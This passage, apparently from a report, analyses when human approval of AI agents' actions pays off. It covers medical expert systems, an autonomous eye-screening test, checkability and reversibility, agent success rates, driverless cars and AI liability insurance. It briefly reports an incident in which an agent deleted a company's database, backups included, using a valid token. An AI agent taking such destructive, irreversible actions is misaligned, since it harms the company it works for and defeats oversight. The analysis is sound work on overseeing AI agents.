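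The Leeds program also suggests that law wasn't the main obstacle. It never became standard in British hospitals, even though malpractice suits were much rarer in Britain than in the United States. Adams and colleagues estimated that their project had saved about £210,000 in direct costs over two years, using computers that cost £2,500 each. But doctors obtained the computer's opinion in only about three quarters of the cases where they could have, and in 40% of those a research assistant operated it for them. Of 76 doctors who answered a survey afterwards, nearly a third complained that the system took too much time when they were busy, while only four disapproved of it on principle.

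### The programs that doctors adopted

Liability was probably not decisive, because doctors use other software whose errors can kill. Electrocardiographs, which record the heart's electrical activity, have long printed a suggested interpretation, and pharmacy and hospital software warns of dangerous drug combinations. In both cases the software gets most of its data without extra typing, since the electrocardiograph records the heart signal itself and someone has to enter the prescription anyway.

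*Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits, 1987) described programs for two other narrow uses, interpreting lung-function tests and the results of electrophoresis, a laboratory method for separating molecules such as proteins. One of the lung programs took its measurements directly from the instruments.

| Explanation for non-use | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
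| Liability | Doctors avoid software whose errors can kill | They adopted heart readings and drug alerts but kept the final decision |
| Slow data entry | Software that gets its data automatically spreads first | Heart readings, drug alerts and lung tests fit |
| Costly upkeep | Software fails where knowledge changes quickly | MYCIN fits, but drug alerts survived because vendors can spread the cost of updates over many customers |
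| Narrow scope | A narrow program succeeds only if its task is common | Heart readings are routine, while meningitis is rare |
| Doctors' resistance | Doctors reject computer advice in general | Few objected on principle |

Slow data entry explains the pattern best. Liability could still have affected how doctors used the software, since they remained responsible for the decision in all of these cases. Liability may also have made drug alerts worse. Vendors risk a lawsuit if they leave out a rare interaction, but including it only annoys doctors, who override most alerts.

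Schwartz and colleagues gave a reason closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the consequences of errors. Rule-based programs had succeeded at jobs such as finding faults in telephone lines, partly because a missed fault is easier to tolerate than a misdiagnosis in a seriously ill patient. Programs also became less dependable as they grew, because new rules interfered with old ones in unforeseen ways. On this view, a hospital would reject a large rule-based program as too unreliable for the stakes, whatever the courts might decide.

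### An eye test that no doctor reads

In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system in any medical specialty that could make a diagnosis autonomously. It detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software determines whether the patient needs a specialist, without a doctor checking the images first. If the disease is absent, the usual advice is to test again in 12 months.

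The evidence came from a trial at primary care clinics of 900 people with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018) compared the software's results with a specialist center's grading of more detailed images. The system identified 87.2% of the patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. Both results exceeded the minimums the researchers had set in advance, 85% and 82.5%. The researchers also had an accepted scale for grading the disease, whereas MYCIN's evaluators had to rely on experts who disagreed about the right treatment.

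About 24% of the participants had more than mild disease. In 1,000 similar patients, the system would catch about 208 of the 238 who had it, miss 30, and refer 71 who didn't have it. Those 71 would see a specialist unnecessarily. A patient whose disease is missed could lose their sight, though the next yearly test offers another chance to catch it.

IDx-DR's maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability in its contracts in place of the clinicians. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), a review, calls this arrangement exceptional. The system's narrow task makes the liability easier to price. If the system missed 30 cases per 1,000 tests, and one missed case in 1,000 led to a successful claim for $500,000, the maker would have to set aside $15 per test. This figure would be much harder to calculate for a program that advised on any illness. A patient could still sue the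 clinic, which would then depend on the maker's ability to pay.

Accepting liability probably helped IDx-DR, but its designers had also removed most of MYCIN's practical problems. A camera supplies the data, so nobody has to answer 50 questions, and the task is common. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* (2023) adds that the result goes directly into the patient's electronic health record. Because these changes came together with the liability promise, we can't tell from this case how much the promise contributed.

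Uptake has been limited. Digital Diagnostics reports that more than 1,000 clinics have deployed the system. If 1,000 clinics each tested five patients a day, 250 days a year, they would reach 1.25 million people a year. That is about 4% of the more than 30 million Americans with diagnosed diabetes, for whom medical societies recommend a yearly eye exam. Payment was one obstacle. National reimbursement came only in 2021, three years after authorization, according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (2023).

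Equipment was another. In 2023 the company funded a study of a version that uses a cheaper, handheld camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) describes the study, which took place at eight primary care sites. Competitors have also entered the market. The FDA cleared a similar system, EyeArt, in 2020, and Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) tested a third, AEYE-DS, on more than 1,200 patients in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

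### Narrow tasks and approval gates

MYCIN is a poor example of a market preferring bounded AI, because it was bounded and still failed. Requiring a doctor's decision didn't make it attractive, and the time it took from doctors was one of its main drawbacks. IDx-DR is useful largely because it doesn't need approval from an eye specialist, who may be hard to find near a primary care clinic.

The history better supports limits on scope. IDx-DR does one job, and its developers could test that job against a fixed standard before selling the system. It couldn't enter clinics without a trial, but the trial also gave clinics a reason to trust a result that no doctor had checked. It is much less certain that hospitals would similarly trust a program that prescribes antibiotics by itself, since specialists still disagree about many prescriptions and a seriously ill patient can't wait a year for another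 test.

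## Whether reversible and easily checked tasks are automated first

IDx-DR's diagnoses are easy to check against an accepted scale, and the next yearly test can catch a case it misses. Autonomy may spread first to tasks like this, where errors are easy to detect and undo. People who expect bounded AI to last and people who expect autonomy to prevail can both accept this hypothesis, but they disagree about whether firms will later stop requiring approval for other tasks.

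Anthropic's data on its customers' agents fit the hypothesis, since nearly half of the actions were for software engineering and under 1% appeared irreversible. But the actions are also concentrated in software because, as Anthropic notes, software engineers were the first to build and use such agents at scale. They would probably have started with their own work even if code were hard to check.

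### Splitting the loss

By the earlier rule, an approval gate pays when the error rate *p*, times the share *d* of errors the reviewer catches, times the loss *L* from an uncaught error, exceeds the cost of review and delay. That loss has two parts:

*L* = (1 − *v*) × *H* + *v* × *c*

*H* is the full harm, *v* is the chance that someone catches and undoes the error in time, and *c* is the cost of undoing it.

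Suppose the insurance company's agent edits the program that calculates premiums. A bad edit would cost $20,000 if it stayed in use, but automatic tests catch 99% of bad edits, and undoing one takes $20 of a programmer's time. *L* is then 0.01 × $20,000 + 0.99 × $20, or about $220.

Now suppose the agent pays a $20,000 repair bill to the wrong builder. The full harm is the same, but the company notices and recovers the money only 30% of the time, at a cost of $100 each time. *L* is 0.7 × $20,000 + 0.3 × $100, or $14,030.

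The reviewer from the earlier example catches 80% of errors and costs $8 per action. She is worth her cost on the edits only if the agent gets more than about 4.5% of them wrong, but she is worth it on the payments until the error rate falls below 0.07%, or about one in 1,400. If one agent does both jobs and slowly improves, the company will stop reviewing its code first, and the agent's error rate will then have to fall by a factor of 64 before the company stops reviewing its payments. The gap may be wider, because a reviewer who catches the same bad edits as the tests saves the company only the $20 repair on each.

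### Checking and undoing are different

An error can be caught and undone only if someone notices it while it is still reversible. If a company notices 95% of errors but can undo only 5% of those, *v* is less than 5%, and it is just as low if the company notices only 5% of errors but can undo 95% of those.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Software in a test environment | A research report |
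| Hard to undo | A sent email | A drug dose |

A programmer can test a piece of software and throw it away if it fails. If an agent emails a claim file to the wrong customer, anyone who compares the address with the file can see the mistake, but nobody can undo the disclosure once the customer has read it.

A research report is easy to withdraw, but checking it may take longer than writing it. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) counts web search among the tasks that are easy to verify, because a reader can click a link to see whether it is real. That exposes an invented source, but the reader has to read a real source to find out whether it supports the claim, and may not know which claims to doubt. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* similarly argues that most household goods have flaws that buyers would pay to remove but don't notice, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

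It is hard to check whether a drug dose was right, because the patient may get worse for reasons unrelated to the drug, and the doctor can't take the dose back.

The email and the report call for different controls. Checking an address before sending takes seconds, and software can often do it. Reviewing the report before publication takes much more work, and a hurried reviewer would miss a lot, so it may be better to publish and correct mistakes as readers find them. This is safe only until someone acts on the report, for example when a client builds a factory because of a consultancy's market forecast.

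### The verifier's law

Ease of checking also affects how good AI becomes at a task. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) proposed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. This is because in reinforcement learning, a checker scores a model's many attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. A developer who can check a task automatically can therefore also train a model on it.

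According to Wei, training works best when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, and many checks can run at once. The score should also track quality closely and rank solutions rather than just pass or fail them. Finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones meets all five conditions. Finding a diet that improves people's health meets almost none, since anyone can propose a diet in a minute but learning whether it works would take years.

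Wei points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of these were easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it looks because researchers prefer benchmarks they can score easily, which leaves few hard-to-verify ones for comparison.

In *Verifiability* (2025), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy proposed a similar rule that includes reversibility. He wrote that AI can practice a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and get an automatic score for each. The same features can also reduce the loss from the agent's mistakes once a company deploys it. In the gate rule, good checks lower both the error rate *p* and the loss *L*, and if they halve both, the expected loss falls by three quarters.

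When an agent practices in a simulation, one of these effects can occur without the other. A developer can reset a simulated bank repeatedly, but a real bank may not recover money sent by mistake. An agent trained this way could make very few payment errors, though each one would still cost as much as before.

### Proofs and video games

In 2026, mathematics provided a good test of what AI can do when a machine checks its work. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks that every step follows. On October 6, OpenAI announced the release of hundreds of results by an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The release included 722 papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean.

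The next day OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). All three withdrawals came from a single sign error, so they are weak evidence that Lean code kept other papers from being withdrawn. An error striking at random would have had a 55% chance of landing in a paper without Lean code. The withdrawals are better evidence that mistakes in mathematics are easy to undo. OpenAI could release hundreds of papers before outsiders had examined them because retracting a bad one a day later did little harm.

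A machine also checks only the statement someone gives it. TheHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes a passage from the same post about 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said it did. In a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, the main theorem in the code is one of the paper's corollaries. The insurance company would face the same limit, because software can confirm that its agent paid no more than the policy allows, but not that a pipe burst.

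Hobbyists use AI agents to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, which used to take teams of volunteers years. The work suits agents because they can automatically compare the result with the original, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. However, the comparison can't show whether a person would find the new code readable.

### OpenAI's success rates by task

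Few office tasks come with a checker as good as Lean or an original game. AI research is a more typical mix of tasks, and OpenAI measured how well its agents did them in *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Between August 1 and October 18, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users.

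Ease of checking doesn't explain this difference very well. If it were all that mattered, one might expect the opposite result, because an engineer can check the serving code by timing it and comparing its output with the old version's, while a missed problem in a training run may stay hidden for days.

A simpler explanation is that noticing a fault is easier than building or repairing something. In *How OpenAI's Performance Factory keeps ChatGPT fast* (2026), OpenAI describes a system of agents that finds and fixes slowdowns, and calls fixing them "the hard part". This is consistent with the verifier's law, which covers only tasks that are possible to solve. A task can be easy to check but still too hard for today's agents.

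The 79% may also depend on how often something goes wrong. If three quarters of the monitoring tasks involved healthy training runs, an agent that always reported "no problem" would be right 75% of the time. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI cautions, according to EconoTimes, that changes in those choices may explain some of the improvement since March.

The 25% success rate is more interesting as evidence about autonomy, because researchers give agents this work even though the agents usually fail. Delegating makes sense if checking is quick. Suppose a job would take an engineer three hours, and checking the agent's attempt takes her ten minutes. At a 25% success rate, delegation saves her an average of 45 minutes of work in exchange for ten minutes of checking. If checking takes an hour, she loses 15 minutes on average. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*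 (2024) likewise argues that an unreliable AI is acceptable where verifying a solution is far easier than producing one.

Engineers can also let the agent work alone until it reaches a step where a mistake would have serious consequences. The Rundown AI cites an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnoses, repairs and tests a broken data pipeline, then asks an engineer whether to deploy the repair.

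Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do because a machine has to be able to score them, which favors clear-cut tasks. He cites an extrapolation from benchmark scores which implies that in September the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. That is 133 times the figure for OpenAI's internal work, about 12 minutes. Some of the gap may have other causes, such as researchers giving agents tasks that were impossible as described, which a benchmark's designers would have removed. But a company that chooses an agent by its benchmark scores should expect worse results on work that nobody can score automatically.

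### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a serious counterexample to the hypothesis that reversible and easily checked tasks are automated first. Nobody can undo a fatal crash, and a person couldn't approve each steering decision in time, so Waymo needs a different reason to trust its cars.

A driverless-car company can show that serious crashes are rare by counting them. If its fleet drives three million miles without one, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below one per million miles, by the same calculation as for the bank's 3,000 loan files. Waymo's insurance claims are evidence of this kind. The loss from each crash is still high.

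A measured error rate can therefore substitute for reversibility, as long as the task is common and the harm shows up quickly. The insurance company handles 10,000 household claims a year, so it could measure an agent's error rate on them, but it couldn't do so for an agent that negotiates a merger once a decade.

A firm can also limit how much harm an agent can do when its actions can't be undone. Anthropic found a group of agents trading cryptocurrency with a high average autonomy score, 7.7 out of 10, but a risk score of only 2.2. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real, but completed trades of this kind are usually irreversible. A trader can still cap the loss, for example by putting only $500 in the agent's account.

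### When the backup disappears too

Companies may also overestimate how reversible their agents' errors are. Suppose the insurance company believes it can catch and undo 99% of bad edits to its premium program. But it keeps its backups on the same storage as the live data, so some errors destroy both, and the true figure is 90%. The average loss per error is then about $2,000 instead of $220. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer is worth her cost if the average loss is above $1,000, so the company should have kept the human review it removed.

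PocketOS similarly found that it had only a three-month-old backup after its agent deleted data. A company can't tell from an agent's success rate whether it could recover its data, because the agent may work perfectly for a year before making an error that affects the backups. The company has to practice restoring its data and keep a copy that the agent can't access.

### Which tasks keep their gates

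Fewer tasks need a person's approval as checking gets easier. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) says that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own results in Lean.

Companies can also make their tasks easier to check. Wei points out that some preparation, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests, can make every later check much faster. The insurance company could pay experts to settle 3,000 old claims carefully, then test each new version of its agent against their decisions. It could also hold large payments for two days, much as Railway delays deletions, so staff have time to stop a bad one.

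Faster checking has its own risks. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. A proof can pass every check and still be a poor foundation for other people's work, and it becomes harder to replace as more of that work depends on it.

Some tasks will probably keep their gates for a long time. Anthropic notes that verifying an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort, which could slow the growth of trust, and leaves open whether these fields will follow the same path as software. Where experts disagree about the right answer, as MYCIN's evaluators did, a developer can't write a reliable answer key. AI also can't do much about results that take years to appear. If a borrower defaults five years after an agent approved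 the loan, and the vendor replaces the model every few months, the bank will learn how good the agent was long after it stopped using that model.

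## Whether insurance restrains autonomy or permits it

A company that can't find out in time whether its agent made a mistake can still pay an insurer to bear part of the loss. The insurer then has a stake in how much the agent does alone, and it can refuse coverage, charge a higher premium or require controls. If it does none of these, the company has less reason to check the agent's work than it would without insurance.

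### The exclusions of January 2026

General liability insurance covers a firm against outsiders' claims of injury, property damage, or harms such as libel and copyright infringement in advertising. Most US insurers build these policies from standard wording by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO added three optional exclusions for generative AI, which the trade magazine Carrier Management lists from Verisk's summaries.

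| Form | What it removes | Type of cover |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | General liability |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | General liability |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage | Products sold and jobs completed |

The forms define generative AI as a trained machine-learning model with the "ability to create content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents. This definition does not depend on how autonomous the system is. For the broadest exclusion to apply, a claim only has to arise out of generative AI. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, warns that a builder who used it for a single estimate could lose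 cover for a later claim on that project.

Suppose a language model drafts the load calculation for a deck, an engineer checks and signs it, and the deck collapses. The insurer could refuse the claim, just as it could if an agent had designed the deck, ordered the lumber and booked the crew by itself. Requiring human approval therefore costs the builder money but does not help preserve coverage.

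The ISO forms matter less for office work, because most errors by office agents cause only financial losses, which general liability policies don't usually cover. The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It applies to claims over any "actual or alleged" use of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone could trigger it.

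### From filings to policies

Insurers moved quickly to get permission for such exclusions. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state filing records for them by July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and that 2,369 were in force. Rosanes also reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed by April. The headline goes further than the count, because an insurer that files one form in 40 states creates dozens of filing records before it changes any policy.

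PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a report by The Information that state regulators approved more than 80% of requests. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* cites a lower approval rate from the data firm Insuraviews, just over 41%, with under 1% rejected. These figures can both be right if regulators hadn't yet decided on most of the other filings that Insuraviews tracked. Of the filings they had decided on, they would have approved about 98%. Regulators who objected cited broad wording, missing definitions, conflicts with state AI laws and the loss of the insurer's duty to defend its customer in court.

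An insurer with permission to use the exclusion may still choose not to. AIG told regulators that claims would probably grow but has no current plans to apply its own exclusion, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. A Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms told Carrier Management that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. A co-founder of Testudo predicted that 95% would do so immediately, but his startup sells replacement cover and would benefit if they did. Competition discourages adoption, since a business that uses AI everywhere can switch to an insurer without the exclusion. The chief executive of Marsh, one of the largest brokers, warned in October that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions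 in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

### Cyber policies and agents with valid access

Cyber insurance covers hacks, data leaks and business lost while a firm's systems are down. In August 2026, cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing wording applied to AI and adding few exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). QBE, for example, still pays when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. In *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, the law firm Fenwick calls cyber policies the most stable source of cover for AI risks.

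These policies are poorly suited to harm that an agent causes when nobody has broken in. A company might give an agent access to its network to repair security flaws, and the agent might expose customers' data in the process. PocketOS's agent deleted the company's database with a valid token, so a cyber insurer could have argued that there was no attack.

Claims Journal reports that some in the industry are discussing an exclusion for costly decisions by an agent that is working as its owner intended. That would tie cover to autonomy much more closely than the ISO forms do. If a clerk approves a bad payment, the loss looks like an ordinary staff error, which another of the firm's policies may cover. If the agent sends the money without approval, possibly no policy will cover the loss. An approval gate would then also help the firm keep the loss insurable.

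ISO confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions for agentic AI, according to CSIS. Whether these would favor gates depends on the wording. Some insurers already exclude autonomous agents, but they also exclude language models and image generators, so a firm gains no coverage by choosing the less autonomous system.

### Who sells cover for AI

A small group of companies sells affirmative AI cover, which is insurance that expressly promises to pay for specified losses caused by AI.

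| Seller | What it pays for | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Accuracy or error rate worse than an agreed level | The AI system itself |
| Armilla | Underperformance, made-up answers, regulatory violations | The model, before it offers cover |
| AIUC | Losses caused by agents | Safeguards, by audit against its own standard |
| Testudo | Claims over the output of vendors' generative AI | Little, since it promises no invasive audits |
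| Harbor | Risk that remains after its software blocks bad actions | Every agent, continuously |

Armilla insures each customer for up to $25 million and AIUC for up to $50 million. PYMNTS reports limits of $2 million to $50 million for standalone policies, with premiums from a few hundred dollars a year to several hundred thousand. These limits are high enough for most claims over a chatbot's answers but far too low for a large class action. Some buyers can't get a policy at all. Testudo turns away companies that develop or customize models, while AXA XL, an established insurer, offers generative AI cover only to companies that develop or deploy their own. Trades Coverage found no product from state-regulated insurers that replaces what contractors lose under the ISO exclusions.

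AIUC's approach comes closest to rewarding a firm for restraining its agents. The company began in 2025 with a plan to combine insurance, audits and a safety standard called AIUC-1 (Fortune, 2025). Harbor, which raised $10 million in October 2026, goes further by setting its own limits on a customer's agents, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026). Neither approach requires a person to approve each action.

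None of these companies appears to publish a set discount for adding an approval gate. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, argues that autonomy should be a primary factor in pricing, because the same model is a modest risk as a drafting tool and a much larger one inside a payment system. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report led by AIUC, recommends prices that depend on a system's specifications and safeguards. These are both proposals, and in practice insurers are still at the stage of asking questions. *When AI goes off-script*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, lists questions underwriters can ask a customer, such as what stops an agent from reaching systems outside its task and whether a written policy forbids certain actions. The law firm expects customers with poor answers to face higher premiums or narrower cover.

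### What insurance does to an approval gate

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Suppose an accounting firm's agent files tax returns for small businesses and gets 1% of them wrong. Each error leads to $5,000 in penalties, which the firm has to repay to the client. A reviewer would catch 80% of the errors, and review and delay cost $8 per return. By the earlier rule, review saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × $5,000, or $40 per return. That is more than the $8 cost, so an uninsured firm should keep the review.

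The firm then buys insurance with a $500 deductible, the part of each loss it still pays itself. The gate is now worth only 0.01 × 0.8 × $500, or $4, to the firm, and it still costs $8.

| Average cost per return | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| To the firm, including review and delay | $5 | $9 |
| To the insurer | $45 | $9 |
| Total | $50 | $18 |

If the firm files 10,000 returns a year, dropping the gate saves it $40,000 and costs its insurer an extra $360,000. An insurer that expects this will charge at least $45 per return. The firm then pays for its own carelessness through the premium, but it still has no reason to bring the reviewer back, because doing so would not lower its premium.

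For most insured agents, the premium probably doesn't depend on the gate, because insurers don't know that the agents exist. AIUC's report cites a March 2026 estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent" cover, under policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some in the industry think the report's warnings are overstated because AIUC sells the alternative to silent cover. But a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market, quoted by CSIS, supports the general point, since its answers rested mostly on opinion because underwriters collected little data on customers' use of AI. Silent cover therefore makes autonomy cheaper for the firm, although no insurer has chosen this outcome.

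### How an insurer can bring the gate back

The simplest remedy is a larger deductible. At the accounting firm's error rate, the gate is worth its $8 cost to the firm once the deductible exceeds $1,000. The insurer doesn't have to know anything about the agent, but the firm gets less protection.

An insurer that does know about the gate can offer a discount for it. The gate saves the insurer $36 per return and costs the firm a little over $4 on balance, so any discount between these amounts leaves both better off.

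The discount makes sense for the insurer only if the reviewer catches enough errors. If she catches just 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's paid testers did with planted dangerous commands, the review saves the insurer about $6 per return, so a $20 discount would lose it $14 on each one. Once the firm has the discount, it may also be tempted to hire a cheaper, more careless reviewer. To prevent this, the insurer could inspect the approval log or plant wrong returns to see whether the reviewer stops them.

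Insurers can also make a control a condition of cover. In 2022 Travelers asked a US federal court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, a manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had claimed to protect its systems with multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but had used it only on its firewall. The company agreed to the cancellation. Losing cover is a powerful threat, but Travelers discovered the problem only after the attack.

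Experience rating, which means raising a customer's premium after it makes claims, requires less inspection. If the accounting firm expects to repay a share *k* of each claim through higher premiums later, an error costs it $500 + $4,500*k*. The gate is worth keeping if this exceeds $1,000, which requires *k* to be more than about 11%. This method suits frequent, moderate losses but is much weaker against a disaster that strikes one firm in a thousand each year, because nearly every careless firm will have a clean record. A record also goes out of date when a vendor replaces the model that produced it.

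If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.1%, human approval saves the insurer and the firm a combined $4 but still costs $8. A well-informed insurer would stop paying for it. Accurate pricing therefore supports human approval only while the agent makes enough mistakes for approval to save more than it costs.

### When one fault causes a thousand claims

Insurers can bear large losses more easily if the losses are unrelated. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI agent's error. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and if the errors are independent, the chance that it pays more than $20 million is under one in 500. Now suppose all the firms use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a single fault costs every firm $1 million. The average payout is still $10 million a year, but in a year when the fault appears,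 the insurer owes $1 billion.

Real deployments fall between these extremes. According to AIUC's report, three model providers are behind more than 80% of deployments, but the firms that use them connect their agents to different tools and data. Even a single company can produce related losses. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes a whole run of defective products, leading to thousands of identical claims.

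An approval gate could reduce this problem, because a thousand firms have different reviewers, who are unlikely to all miss the same mistake unless they have all stopped checking. A cap on what each agent can do may be more useful to the insurer, because the insurer can add up the caps. If none of the thousand agents can move more than $2,500 a day, a fault that lasts one day can't misdirect more than $2.5 million in payments.

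Insurers may prefer to exclude the risk. AIUC's report calls for much more affirmative AI cover, yet it advises insurers to exclude losses they can't currently absorb, such as those from a failure at the company that supplies the model. A firm with such a policy would be covered for losses from its own badly configured agent but not for those from a supplier's failure, which it could do least about.

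### Insurers as regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can reduce moral hazard and often regulate behavior better than governments do. An insurer has data on past losses and loses money if it misjudges a risk, while a government inspector usually has less information and no money at stake. Insurers can reward safe customers with lower prices, inspect their premises, advise them and pay for research.

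History offers some support. In 1894 insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment for fire hazards, and its mark became a condition of insurance. AIUC's report also credits insurers' inspectors and engineers with helping to halve workplace injury rates in the United States between 1926 and 1945, though this followed laws that had made accident insurance compulsory for employers. The electrical example is relevant to autonomy because the laboratory's standards made appliances safe enough to run unattended. Insurers imposed limits on the design and did not need anyone to approve each use.

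*The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (Abraham and Schwarcz, 2022) argues that such successes are less common than the theory suggests. An insurer can profit from a dangerous activity if it charges enough, so it doesn't necessarily need the activity to become safer. Inspection is expensive, and if one insurer pays to discover which safeguards work, its competitors can copy what it learns. A customer that dislikes strict conditions can also move to a less demanding insurer.

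Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI, and its record mostly supports the skeptics. CSIS summarizes a 2025 study by Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security and enforced their requirements unevenly. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance more attacks. Insurers did become stricter, and many began to require multifactor authentication, but this took years and came only after ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020.

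CSIS accepts most of this criticism and concludes that cyber insurers failed because they never built ways to see inside their customers' systems. AI insurers may have an advantage here. An underwriter can run an agent through thousands of test cases before setting a price, which it can't do with a company's employees, and can check the agent's logs afterwards to see what it did. But Testudo advertises that it doesn't require invasive audits, which is the kind of competition Abraham and Schwarcz describe.

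Insurers would also have to require different controls. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies underwriters with evidence about AI risks, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. In 329 of them, no standard cyber control would have helped, according to *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026). Multifactor authentication, for example, can confirm who logged in but not whether an agent's decision was correct or within its authority. Publicly reported incidents aren't a random sample, and Kenneally has a commercial interest in the result, but controls designed to keep intruders out would probably do little to prevent mistakes by an authorized agent.

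### Waymo's claims record

With good data, insurers can compare the risk of driverless cars with that of human drivers. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims from 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars against a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. The benchmark came from about 500,000 claims over more than 200 billion miles.

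| Type of claim | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

Two injury claims is a small number, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If Waymo's true rate were high enough to produce more than about seven claims over that distance, two or fewer would be very unlikely. The comparison is also limited because both claims were still open, so Waymo might not have to pay them, and because the cars didn't drive on every kind of road that people use. Waymo helped write the study, though an insurance claim is harder to redefine than a company's own count of its accidents.

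An insurer with these figures has no reason to want a person at the wheel. It could charge much less for the autonomous car than for a human driver and still make a profit, provided that repairs and injuries cost about the same per claim. But the record can't be what first made Waymo's autonomy possible, because the company opened driverless rides to the public in 2020, years before the study. Waymo also belongs to Alphabet, which could pay for many crashes itself. California requires companies that test or deploy driverless cars there to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, but they can use a bond or their own funds instead of insurance.

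Few office agents could build a similar record. Car insurers have a century of human claims for comparison, but nobody has comparable data on how often human accountants misread contracts.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah's Department of Commerce announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic, a health startup, renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The state relaxed its usual rules so that the system could eventually renew them without a doctor's approval. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes pain medication, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctronic bought a malpractice policy that covers the system's decisions much as it would a doctor's.

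In the pilot, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system can act alone in that class. If they find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1.2%, by the same calculation as for the bank's loan files. The system could still make one serious mistake in every 200 renewals, so the reviews can catch a plainly bad system but can't show that a system is as safe as a doctor.

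The insurer presumably also relied on the task being narrow. A renewal continues a drug that a doctor has already chosen and the patient has already taken, and the exclusions remove several of the drugs most open to abuse. IDx-DR similarly combined a narrow task with a financial guarantee, since its maker accepts liability for its eye tests. But in Utah the state gave permission, and the insurance made that decision easier to defend because a patient harmed by a bad renewal could claim from someone able to pay.

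### Firms without cover

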